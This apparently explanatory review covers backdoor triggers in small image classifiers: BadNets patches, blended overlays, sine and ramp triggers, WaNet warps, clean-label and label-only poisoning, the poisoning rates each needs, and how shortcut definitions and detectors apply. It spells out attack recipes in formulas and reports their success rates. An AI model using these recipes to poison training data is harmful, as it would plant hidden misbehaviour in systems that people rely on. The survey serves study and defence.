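# Backdoor triggers and shortcut learning in small image classifiers

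## The standard backdoor experiment on a small image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9 or the types of traffic sign. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. An attacker who can add altered pictures to those examples can plant a backdoor, a learned rule that assigns any input carrying a trigger to a label the attacker chose, while the network handles other inputs normally. The trigger is a change to the image, in the simplest case a few bright pixels in one corner. Testing the trained network on ordinary pictures does not reveal the backdoor, because they do not carry the trigger.

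Most of what researchers know about such backdoors comes from one experiment, repeated with variations since 2017. Researchers take a small public dataset, stamp a trigger on some of the training images, change the labels of those images, train a network and measure two percentages. The experiment takes little compute, and Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) evaluated 11,492 pairings of an attack with a defence in *BackdoorBench*.

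### What the network computes

The first of these experiments, in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), used a small convolutional network. Its input is a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image of a handwritten digit. The first layer has 16 filters, each a 5-by-5 grid of weights. Each filter slides across the image, and at every position the network multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, adds up the products and a constant, and replaces a negative sum with zero. This sliding operation is called a convolution. Each filter produces a 24-by-24 map, with large values where the image matches the filter's pattern. Averaging over 2-by-2 blocks shrinks each map to 12 by 12. The second layer has 32 filters, each of which works on all 16 maps at once, so it can respond to combinations of the first layer's patterns. Another round of averaging leaves 512 numbers.

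Two fully connected layers follow, in which every output depends on every input. The first turns the 512 numbers into another 512. The second turns those into ten scores, and a function called softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that sum to one. The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. In symbols, every layer but the last computes

$$a_i = \phi(W_i\,a_{i-1} + b_i),$$

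where $a_{i-1}$ is the list of numbers coming in, $W_i$ and $b_i$ are the layer's weights and constants, and $\phi$ is the step that sets negative values to zero. The numbers in $a_i$ are the layer's activations. The last list of activations before the final layer, 512 numbers here, is the network's representation of the image. The final layer has nothing else to go on, so two images with nearly the same representation get nearly the same probabilities, however different they look.

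This network's roughly 280,000 weights start out random. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a number that gets smaller as the network gives higher probability to the label attached to a training image. The loss is usually minus the logarithm of that probability. The training program takes a small batch of images, works out which way to move each weight to reduce the batch's loss, moves all the weights a small step, and repeats this with the next batch, usually making many passes through the data. Any pattern in the image that helps predict the attached label can lower the loss, whether or not it is part of the digit's shape.

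### BadNets

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. The customer tests the trained network on held-out images before accepting it. The customer also fixes the number and size of the layers, so a dishonest trainer cannot add a separate trigger detector. The same weights that recognise digits must also detect the trigger, and whether they could do both was an open question in 2017.

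BadNets tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, where a network trained on the unmodified images reached 99.5% accuracy. It used two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. That corner is dark in the original images, so no ordinary digit would set off the backdoor by accident. BadNets then added stamped copies of randomly chosen training images to the training set, with new labels, and trained the network again.

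In the first series of attacks, Gu and colleagues labeled stamped copies of one digit as another digit, testing all 90 such pairs with the single-pixel trigger. Measured against the attacker's label, the error on stamped test images never exceeded 0.09%. On clean images, the 90 networks had error rates between 0.45% and 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for the network trained without a backdoor. In a second attack, the network had to classify every stamped digit as the next digit up, so the attacker's intended label depended on both the mark and the digit. The network failed to give that label on only 0.56% of stamped images. Gu and colleagues found filters in its first layer that responded to the trigger and seemingly to little else.

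The traffic-sign test was closer to a real hazard, but its results were less clear-cut. It used a larger network that finds signs in photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. The networks backdoored with these triggers labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stamped stop signs as speed limits, respectively. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a network trained without a backdoor, and Gu and colleagues call these figures comparable. But the bomb network's accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3% without the backdoor, and a customer who checked each class separately might well have noticed. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office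 and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence. This single photograph showed that the trigger need not be a digital edit.

They then retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might after downloading it for a new task. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs stamped with the trigger. The same stamp lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points when the original network had no backdoor, so part of the backdoor had survived retraining.

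Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, credit BadNets with the first proof that poisoned training data can put a backdoor into a convolutional network. Other groups published related attacks in the same year as BadNets. BadNets is out of date as a guide to how much poisoned data an attacker needs. Its digit experiments used training sets in which 10%, 33% or 50% of the images carried the trigger, and the finding that 10% was enough was new at the time. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a systematic comparison of trigger sizes, colours and positions, used only 0.5% to 2% because they considered larger shares unrealistic for the amounts of data that modern systems need.

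### The attack as a formula

Let $G$ be the stamping function, which takes an image $x$ and returns the same image with the trigger on it. For a patch,

$$G(x) = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot v,$$

where $v$ holds the trigger's pixels, $m$ is a mask with the value 1 where the patch sits and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Fainter or less regular triggers need a different $G$, but the rest of the recipe stays as it is.

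The attacker chooses a target label $t$ and a poisoning rate $r$. From a training set of $n$ labelled images $(x_i, y_i)$ the attacker picks a set $P$ of $rn$ images that do not belong to class $t$, and replaces each pair $(x_i, y_i)$ with $(G(x_i), t)$. Training then looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i\notin P} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\,y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{i\in P} L\big(f_\theta(G(x_i)),\,t\big),$$

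with $f_\theta$ for the network's output and $L$ for the loss. The two sums are separate only on paper. The training program runs the same procedure on every image, and whoever runs it need not know that $P$ exists.

The experiment measures clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the network classifies correctly, and the attack success rate, the share of stamped test images from classes other than $t$ that the network labels $t$. The attack success rate excludes images from class $t$ because the network should label them $t$ anyway. On a dataset with ten equal classes, including them would give a network with no backdoor a score of about 10%. The formula Abad and colleagues give does not mention this exclusion, which may be why several of their failed attacks on ten-class datasets score around 10% rather than near zero.

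A poisoning rate that is low across the whole training set can be much higher within the target class. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images, exactly 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. Suppose the target label is "airplane" and the poisoning rate is 1%. The attacker takes 500 images from the other nine classes, about 56 from each, stamps them and relabels them as airplanes. The airplane class now holds 5,500 images, of which 9.1% are stamped. Guo and colleagues call this share the class poisoning ratio. A defender would therefore find one suspicious image in a hundred across the whole training set, but one in eleven within the airplane class. At a rate of 10%, the attacker stamps 5,000 images, and half of the airplane class is stamped. At 0.1%, the attacker stamps 50 images, which make up just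 under 1% of the class.

(Gu and colleagues added stamped copies and kept the originals, whereas Abad and colleagues swapped them in so that the size of the training set stayed fixed. At a 1% rate the difference is negligible.)

Clean accuracy and attack success rate are typically lower on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With a BadNets patch at a 10% poisoning rate, *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports a clean accuracy of 91.32% and an attack success rate of 95.03%. At a 5% rate, *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023) reports 92.35% and 89.52%. The same kind of network trained without poisoned data reached 93.65% in BackdoorBench. The backdoor therefore seems to lower clean accuracy by between one and two and a half points, although some of that difference may be variation between laboratories.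 A user who receives only the backdoored network has no clean network to compare it with, and an accuracy of 91% does not look alarming on its own.

### The usual datasets and networks

Most of the evidence comes from four datasets. The accuracies below are for models trained without a backdoor. The MNIST accuracy is for the small network of Gu and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues measured the other three with PreAct-ResNet18.

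| Dataset | Pictures | Classes | Training / test images | Pixels | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits, grey | 10 | 70,000 in all | 28 × 28 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | 32 × 32 | 93.65% |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | 32 × 32 | 98.11% |
| Tiny ImageNet | animals, objects, scenes | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | 64 × 64 | 57.81% |

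PreAct-ResNet18 is a variant of ResNet-18, an eighteen-layer convolutional network with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The other common choice is VGG-19, which is about as deep but has no residual connections. The choice of dataset affects conclusions about defences as well as attacks. Wu and colleagues found that most defences did much worse on Tiny ImageNet than on datasets with smaller images or fewer classes, so success on CIFAR-10 alone does not show that a defence works on harder datasets.

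### What the attacker controls and what the defender holds

The attacker in BadNets controls the whole training process, and in some runs Gu and colleagues changed the step size and batch size to get training to converge. Later surveys still classify the method as data poisoning, because stamping and relabelling images is normally enough, and most experiments now assume an attacker who can do only that. Guo and colleagues call these two situations full control and partial control. An attacker with full control can write a special loss, or optimise the trigger and the weights together. An attacker with partial control contributes images to a dataset that someone else will train on, and may or may not be able to choose their labels. An attacker who can't choose the labels must use clean-label poisoning, in which every altered image keeps its correct label.

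Defenders differ in what they have access to. One who holds the training data can find and remove poisoned images, or change the training procedure so that the model does not learn the backdoor. One who downloads a finished model has no poisoned images to examine, and must look for traces of a backdoor in the weights, search for a trigger by testing candidates, or alter the model to remove any backdoor it may contain, usually with the help of a small set of clean images. A third kind of defender operates a model and can inspect only the incoming images, perhaps without access to the weights. This defender has little time per image, but during an attack the input contains the real trigger, which the second defender does not have.

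A high success rate in one of these positions is weak evidence of success in another. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, concentrated on the finished model and ran competing teams' detectors on models that the teams had never had access to. The tests began with image classifiers and later extended to text and other domains. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports 19,264 trained models for these tests, roughly half of them with backdoors.

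### Two attacks that are not backdoors

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often invisibly, so that a clean network, one trained without tampering, gets it wrong. The attacker searches the trained network for an existing weakness. In a backdoor attack, the attacker picks the trigger first, and training makes the network respond to it. Gu, Liu and colleagues, in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*, regard the backdoor as the more powerful attack on traffic signs because the attacker can choose a trigger as simple as a plain yellow square, whereas an adversarial sticker must have whatever pattern the search finds.

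An attacker can also poison data just to make a network less accurate. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work on jointly trained networks in which poisoning 10% of the data caused the network to misclassify one class 99% of the time. These errors occur on ordinary pictures, so a routine accuracy test would probably expose them, whereas a backdoor leaves accuracy on clean pictures close to normal.

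A backdoor can be clearly distinguished from an adversarial example if one knows how the network was trained, but a defender with only the finished model does not know this. If a small patch reliably changes the network's answer, it could be a planted trigger or it could exploit a weakness that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe the two as very similar in behaviour. To keep them apart, they tried, within reason, to make their test models robust to adversarial examples.

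## When a trigger counts as a shortcut

In the BadNets experiment, a stamp in one corner of the image predicts the target label, although the customer who ordered the network wanted it to recognise digits by their shape. Networks also learn unwanted cues without an attack. A classifier whose training images show cows almost only in pastures may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. Whether a planted trigger also counts as a shortcut depends on the definition.

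### Two definitions

Every trained network computes a decision rule that relates images to labels. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that gives the right labels on the training images and on new images from the same source, but not on images that differ systematically from these. The intended solution gives the right labels on all three sets of images. A rule that works only on the training images is a case of overfitting.

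In their example, a three-layer network learned to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the layout changed, so it had learned location rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. Tests on images from the same source can't distinguish these rules, and the training images don't show that people intended the network to use shape.

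Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, kept the core of this definition but wanted it to cover where shortcuts come from. In their version a task maps a set of input features $F_{\text{input}}$ to a set of target features $F_{\text{target}}$, here the labels. A subset $F_{\text{relevant}}\subseteq F_{\text{input}}$ holds the intended features. A function $c(f_i,f_j)$ between 0 and 1 measures how strongly two features correlate in the dataset. The correlation is spurious if

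$$f_i\in F_{\text{input}}\setminus F_{\text{relevant}}\quad\text{and}\quad f_j\in F_{\text{target}},$$

however strong it is, and even if it is perfect. A shortcut appears when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. The definition thus has one condition on the data and another on the model, and a dataset can meet the first without the model meeting the second.

Some spurious correlations exist in the world. Waterbirds, for example, spend more time near water. Others come from the way people collected the data, for instance if one photographer signed all the waterbird pictures. Steinmann and colleagues place triggers in the second group. The attacker adds a feature $f_{\text{adv}}$ to the inputs and makes it correlate with the target label, though the two are unrelated in the world. Tests on unpoisoned networks in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) support this.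 Trigger patterns produced the target label about as often as chance would, roughly 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet.

The test-based definition fits BadNets with one complication. A BadNets network outputs the target label when the stamp is present and otherwise classifies by shape. This rule works on the training images and ordinary test images but fails on stamped test images, which is the pattern the definition requires. But Geirhos and colleagues assume that the intended solution also fits the training images, and here it can't, because a perfect shape recogniser's output would differ from the training label on every relabelled image. A network can fit those images only by using the stamp or memorising them one by one.

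### Grass behind cows and a stamp in the corner

Most photographs of cows have grass in them, whereas a trigger may sit on one training image in a hundred or fewer. The trigger makes up for this by being a better predictor. Take the CIFAR-10 example with 500 stamped images among 5,500 labelled "airplane". In that training set

$$P(\text{airplane}\mid\text{stamp})=1,\qquad P(\text{stamp}\mid\text{airplane})\approx 0.09.$$

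The cow example is closer to the reverse. $P(\text{grass}\mid\text{cow})$ is high, but $P(\text{cow}\mid\text{grass})$ is well below one because sheep and horses stand on grass too. A symmetric measure such as $c$ does not show which of the two conditional probabilities is high. The Pearson correlation, the most common choice, is only 0.29 for the stamp and the airplane label, even though every stamped image is labeled airplane.

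Shortcuts that don't come from attacks can also be rare. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a fixed pattern to a few correctly labelled training images of one class. They then counted the test images on which the pattern raised the predicted probability of that class by more than 0.1. When the pattern was strong random noise across the whole image, altering one to three images out of 50,000 or more clearly increased that count. They also tested real surroundings, such as autumn scenery or dim light. They removed all training photographs with one kind of surroundings, put back a few that showed a single class, and checked how often the network assigned that class to other objects in the same surroundings. Putting back ten photographs produced a significant effect in five of nine trials. The effect is weaker than a backdoor,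 since a 0.1 rise in probability often doesn't change the predicted class.

Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a network's reliance on grass, because the test photographs of cows have grass in them and the shortcut still works. It does not reveal the backdoor either, because no test image carries the stamp. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make its predictions. The X-rays from new hospitals exposed this shortcut, but new data would expose a backdoor only if it happened to contain the trigger.

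The clearest difference between a backdoor trigger and an accidental shortcut such as grass is that somebody chose the trigger. This difference is also the least useful one to a defender, because people plant shortcuts for other reasons too. Steinmann and colleagues mention watermarks that mark a model's owner and datasets that researchers build to test robustness. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) discusses "unlearnable examples", training images with added noise that makes any network trained on them do very badly on ordinary test images. The noise is a deliberate shortcut but not a backdoor. Intention may not matter at all for repairing a model, since *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) treats backdoors and spurious correlations together.

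### Replacing the intended features or overriding them

Whether the network still learns the intended features matters more than any of these four points. A natural shortcut can replace those features across a whole class. If every picture of a sheep contains the same cue and no other picture does, training can bring the loss close to zero without the network learning anything about sheep.

A backdoor usually leaves the intended features in place and overrides them when the trigger is present. In the airplane example, 5,000 images in the target class and 44,500 in the other nine classes have no stamp, so the network still has to learn what airplanes, birds and trucks look like to classify them correctly. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives more direct evidence from a network with a simple branch beside the usual deep one. Most poisoned images form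 a tight cluster in the simple branch's representations, but they are scattered in the deep branch's, often near their true classes. This suggests that the features of the original object survive under the trigger. However, the simple branch is designed to draw the backdoor away from the deep one, so an ordinary network may separate the trigger from the object's features less clearly.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) describes a clear case of replacement. Bacha and George put a red square in the bottom right corner of the training images of sheep, left the cows alone, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. On test images without squares, the network often labelled sheep as cows. The square looks just like a BadNets trigger, and the network used it as a shortcut, but this is not a backdoor, because the network failed on ordinary sheep.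 A routine test would have shown the problem, though not its cause. A heat map of the pixels behind one of these mistakes highlighted the sheep, since the square was not in the picture. The square showed up only when they traced the mistake back to the training images.

They also trained a small convolutional network on three CIFAR-10 classes (dog, ship and automobile), varying the share of dog images with the patch from none to all. As the share rose, the network soon began to label patched ships as dogs, but it still recognised unpatched dogs until nearly every dog in the training set had the patch. The patch therefore overrides the intended features at moderate shares and replaces them near 100%. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, found the same limit with all ten classes. When they poisoned every image in the target class, the network misclassified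 the whole class when the trigger was absent. At shares of up to 25% of the class, they saw no apparent effect on test accuracy.

### A trigger that agrees with the label

The stamped images in these experiments kept their correct labels, so a network could learn to classify them from the intended features alone. Turner and colleagues found that this made the network unlikely to learn to rely on the trigger. They put the BadNets corner pattern on up to 25% of the target class (1,250 images), and the attack success rate rose above 50% for only one of the ten classes. When they made the images harder to recognise before stamping them, 75 stamped images were enough to raise the rate above 50% for half the classes.

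In the first of these attacks, the trigger is spuriously correlated with the label, but the network mostly ignores it, so it is not a shortcut. In the second, the same kind of mark becomes a shortcut. Turner and colleagues found that the loss on the poisoned images was low with the trigger but stayed high throughout training when they removed it, which showed that the network depended on it. The formal definition therefore needs its condition on the model to distinguish the two cases.

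Bacha and George's result with patched ships seems to contradict the failed attack, since their dogs were also correctly labelled. The most likely explanation is that a small network fits fewer training images using their intended features, so a patch can contribute more, but neither experiment tested this. Whether such an attack fails also depends on the trigger. According to *Checkerboard* (2026), a fixed pattern computed from a formula, without training or access to the data, plants highly effective clean-label backdoors at low poisoning rates. *Narcissus* (2022) used an optimised trigger and needed to poison only 0.05% of the training set, and clean accuracy stayed good.

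### Changing only the labels

In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes labels but leaves every training image as it was. The attacker might be a contractor paid to label a company's photographs. If the contractor gave the target label to every picture taken on a cloudy day, the network could learn to associate clouds with that label.

The actual attack in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses a feature less noticeable than clouds. On CIFAR-10, the attacker computes a randomly weighted sum of the pixels in each image's bottom right 3-by-3 square and gives the target label to the 5% of images with the highest sums. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker changes those pixels slightly until the sum is high enough. A ResNet-20 gave the target label to 48.2% of images altered this way, and to 89.9% of the test images from other classes whose sums were already high.

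Steinmann and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a feature to the inputs. Here the feature was already in the images, and the attacker adds only its correlation with the target label. The trigger still meets the formal definition of a shortcut, since the network was not meant to classify animals by nine pixels in a corner. It fits the definition of a backdoor less well, because a backdoored network is supposed to handle ordinary images normally, and about 5% of ordinary test images should have a high sum by chance. If 89.9% of those get the target label, the backdoor causes errors on up to 4.5% of ordinary images from other classes.

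### Camera traces in large vision encoders

Large datasets naturally contain patterns too faint to see, so such a pattern is not necessarily the work of an attacker. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, such as those of JPEG compression or focal length. They tested vision encoders, networks that turn images into representations for other programs to use. These are much larger than the networks in most backdoor experiments.

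They first showed that such traces correlate with content. In a web-scraped collection, photographs with captions about football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land. In ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the association between JPEG settings and class is weak, at 0.047 in the 1,000-class version and 0.067 in the larger one on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoders trained on the larger version were nonetheless more sensitive to these settings.

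To test for cause and effect, Stojnić and colleagues assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 JPEG settings, recompressed a chosen share of the training images with their class's setting, and trained a ResNet-50 on the result. As the share rose, accuracy increased on test images with the same link between class and compression. On the original test images, accuracy did not noticeably change at first, then fell. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by this pattern. When all the training images had their class's setting, the plotted representations of two classes were almost completely mixed and separated by compression setting instead, so the shortcut had largely replaced the intended features.

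The effect is much smaller at natural strength. Stojnić and colleagues used the encoder's representations to classify each test image by its most similar training images. In one test, only training images of the right class shared the test image's compression, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes did. For a ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet, accuracy differed by 2.7 points between the two tests, whereas a BadNets trigger changes the answer on around nine images in ten. Adding blur, colour changes and greyscale images to the training cut the gap to 1.4 points. It also raised accuracy on a test set of sketches from 26.4% to 30.0%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 0.9 points. These camera traces influence the answer much less than a trigger does, but they show that a faint, machine-readable pattern linked to a class does not prove tampering.

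### What a detector can use

Under the formal definition, the BadNets stamp, the red square on the sheep, the relabelled corner pixels and the working clean-label triggers are all shortcuts, as are grass and JPEG settings. The trigger that Turner and colleagues' network mostly ignored is not a shortcut. Detecting a shortcut therefore doesn't establish that there was an attack, and nothing else in the pixels or weights shows whether someone intended one.

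A detector can search the training data for a small group of images within one class that share a feature the rest of the class lacks. With BadNets, the content of those images also belongs to a different class from their label. Clean-label poisoning removes this mismatch, while a clean-image backdoor keeps it but adds no stamp for the detector to find. Once the model is trained, a detector can search for one small change that makes the model assign a single label to images from every other class. When the model is in use, a detector can check whether the prediction stays the same as the image changes around a suspected trigger.

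If the trigger only overrides the intended features, covering it should restore the right label, and removing the backdoor should not require retraining the network to recognize its classes. Neither is true of the sheep network, because it relied on the square to recognize sheep from the start.

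## How poisoned training images are made

To poison an image, an attacker decides how to change its pixels and whether to change its label. BadNets takes the simplest option for both, pasting a small patch over the image and relabelling it. Anyone looking through the target class can spot the result, such as a frog labelled "airplane" with a bright square in the corner. Most later attacks use a less visible trigger, keep the correct labels, or both. These changes usually require a higher poisoning rate or make the backdoor less reliable.

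### Patches and overlays

A BadNets patch completely replaces the pixels under it. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, mixed the trigger with the image instead. With the mask $m$ and trigger $v$ from the BadNets formula, and a blend ratio $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the poisoned image is

$$G(x) = (1-\alpha m)\odot x + \alpha m\odot v.$$

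Setting $\alpha=1$ gives the BadNets patch, while setting $m$ to 1 everywhere gives an overlay across the whole image, $G(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha v$. At $\alpha=0.2$, each pixel of the overlaid image is 80% original image and 20% trigger.

Chen and colleagues overlaid a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise on images to attack a network that recognised 1,283 people in about 600,000 video frames. At $\alpha=0.2$, the cartoon showed through like a watermark, but the noise was hard to notice. An attacker can use a low $\alpha$ in the training images, which somebody may inspect, and a higher one when attacking the trained network. When 115 training images carried the noise at $\alpha=0.2$, the attack succeeded on 1.8% of test images with $\alpha=0.1$, 53.7% with $\alpha=0.2$ and 97.4% with $\alpha=0.5$.

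Very faint overlays can reduce accuracy on ordinary faces. With 1,154 training images that carried the cartoon at $\alpha=0.02$, this accuracy fell from 97.83% to 95.59%. At $\alpha=0.05$, it was 97.22%. The drop is probably because a face with a 2% overlay is almost an ordinary face with the wrong name, so training on it also affects how the network labels ordinary faces.

The 115 noise images were about 0.02% of the data. But the dataset averaged about 470 frames per person, so 115 poisoned images would make up about a fifth of the images under an average person's name.

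Chen and colleagues also used glasses as triggers, blending them into the training images at $\alpha=0.2$ and showing them at full strength in testing. With 57 poisoned images, the success rate was above 90% for medium-sized purple sunglasses but 7.25% for large black-framed glasses, perhaps because the black frames cover less of the face. The attack also worked with a pair of real sunglasses, worn by five people. When each person was tested, the training data included photographs of the other four wearing the sunglasses. The attack succeeded every time for two people with 40 poisoned images, but stayed below 100% for the other three even with 200.

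Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, added the trigger to the image without dimming the image itself, so that $G(x)=x+v$. Their trigger for traffic signs was a sine wave,

$$v(i,j)=\Delta\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{w}\right),$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column of a pixel, $w$ is the width of the image, $f$ is the number of waves across it and $\Delta$ is the strength. The value depends only on the column, so the overlay consists of soft vertical stripes. With $f=6$ and $\Delta=20$ on a sign 32 pixels wide, the stripes repeat about every five pixels and change the brightness by at most 20 of 255 levels.

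For handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues used a ramp, $v(i,j)=j\Delta/w$, which brightens the image gradually from left to right. The digits have an almost uniform dark background, so a network easily detects a ramp too faint for people to see. The network had trouble detecting the ramp on the busier traffic sign images, so the researchers switched to stripes.

### Warped images and triggers that vary with the image

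Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, added nothing to the picture and instead moved its existing pixels slightly, because people are bad at noticing small, smooth distortions. The attacker creates one warping field $M$, which holds a small displacement for every pixel, and applies it to every poisoned image:

$$G(x)=\mathcal W(x,M),\qquad M=\phi\big(\uparrow\!(s\,\psi(R))\big).$$

Here $R$ is a coarse $k\times k$ grid of random displacements, $\psi$ rescales them to an average size of 1, and $s$ sets the strength. The arrow stands for smooth interpolation from the coarse grid to the full image, and $\phi$ clips displacements that would point outside the image. The function $\mathcal W$ then gives each pixel the value at its displaced position, averaging neighbouring pixels when that position falls between them. Nguyen and Tran used $k=4$ and $s=0.5$, which typically shifts the picture by less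 than a pixel.

In one study, 40 people heard an explanation of each attack and then tried to sort 25 original and 25 altered images of traffic signs. They mistook 38.6% of the warped signs for originals, compared with 8.7% of the signs with a patch and 1.4% of those with a blended overlay. Guessing would have given 50%. Some of the warped signs were recognizable because a circle was not quite round or an edge curved slightly.

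On CIFAR-10, the WaNet network had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%. The attack also worked on 96% of warped images that Nguyen and Tran displayed on a screen and photographed with a phone. But the attacker had full control over training in these tests. When they simply trained on warped, relabelled images, the success rate was similar, but the network learned small pixel-level traces of the warping procedure rather than the warp itself. Nguyen and Tran changed the training procedure to prevent this.

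The sine wave adds the same numbers to every image. A fixed warp does not, since shifting a plain patch of sky changes nothing while shifting an edge changes several pixels. In SSBA, an attack that Abad and colleagues tested alongside WaNet, the attacker's own pattern differs from image to image as well. A trained encoder network $E$ takes the image and a string $c$ that the attacker has chosen, and hides the string in the image through faint changes to the pixels:

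$$G(x)=E(x,c).$$

The string can stay the same across images, but the changes that encode it depend on the image, so a pattern copied from one poisoned image may not work on another.

In Abad and colleagues' tests, the subtler triggers needed more poisoned images. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the highest success rates were 99% for BadNets, 90% for SSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, SSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet 12%. WaNet's result is far below the figure Nguyen and Tran reported, but they poisoned 10% of the images and trained the whole network. Abad and colleagues usually retrained only the last layer of networks that already had good general features.

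### Poisoning without changing the labels

Wrong labels can expose poisoned images even when the trigger is invisible. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss on each of 50,000 training images, of which 100 carried a trigger and a wrong label. About 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, or one in 15, compared with one in 500 across the whole training set. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes poisoned images with changed labels as often the easiest kind to detect by screening the training data.

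Clean-label poisoning avoids this problem, because the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class $t$. But the network can then classify them without the trigger. With the usual loss $L=-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the network gives to class $t$, the derivative of the loss with respect to the score $z_t$ of that class is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=p_t-1.$$

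A frog with the trigger patch, relabelled "airplane", starts with $p_t$, the predicted probability of its assigned label, near 0. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that label's logit is $p_t-1$, so it starts near $-1$. It stays large in magnitude until the network learns to use the patch, so each training step strengthens the response to the patch. A correctly labelled airplane with the same patch may soon reach $p_t=0.99$ because of its wings. The derivative is then only $-0.01$, and the image hardly strengthens the response to the patch any further. An attacker who keeps the correct labels therefore has to make the wings harder to use or choose a trigger that the network learns faster than the wings.

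Turner and colleagues made the intended features harder to use, in two ways. One uses adversarial examples. The attacker takes a separately trained network with weights $\theta'$ and searches for the small change to the image that raises that network's loss the most,

$$x_{\text{adv}}=\underset{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}{\arg\max}\;L\big(f_{\theta'}(x'),t\big),$$

and then adds the trigger. Changes that mislead one network often mislead others, so the victim's network also finds the image hard to classify. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the image harder for the network, but at some point it looks wrong to a person too.

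The other way uses a generative network $g$, which turns a list of numbers into a picture. The attacker finds the list $z_1$ that best reproduces an image from the target class and the list $z_2$ that best reproduces an image from another class, then uses the picture $g(\tau z_1+(1-\tau)z_2)$ for some $\tau$ between 0 and 1. This picture is partway towards the other class, but with a suitable $\tau$ it still looks correctly labelled. These alterations explain why 75 stamped images could succeed when 1,250 unaltered ones had mostly failed.

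Barni and colleagues left the intended features intact and used a trigger that covers the whole image. They added this trigger, a ramp with $\Delta=30$, to between 20% and 40% of the training images of one digit. The network still classified more than 97% of ordinary digits correctly. With the ramp on 20% of the class and the same strength in testing, the attack's success rate ranged from 23% when the target was the digit 4 to 77% when it was 2. With 40% of the class and twice the strength in testing, it ranged from 86% to 99% across the four targets they tried. The attack weakened quickly when less than 20% of the class had the ramp. They estimated that keeping the labels correct requires about ten times as many poisoned images as changing them.

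In its review of earlier attacks, *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* also says that clean-label attacks generally need higher poisoning rates and succeed less often. That is true of the early attacks, but both the poisoning rate needed and the success rate depend heavily on the trigger. Guo and colleagues cite a comparison on traffic signs with 20% of the target class poisoned. A trigger that imitates reflections in a window pane succeeded 91% of the time, and Barni and colleagues' overlay 73%. The optimised trigger in *Narcissus* required poisoning only 0.5% of the target class, which would be 25 images on a dataset like CIFAR-10.

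### Size, position, colour and poisoning rate

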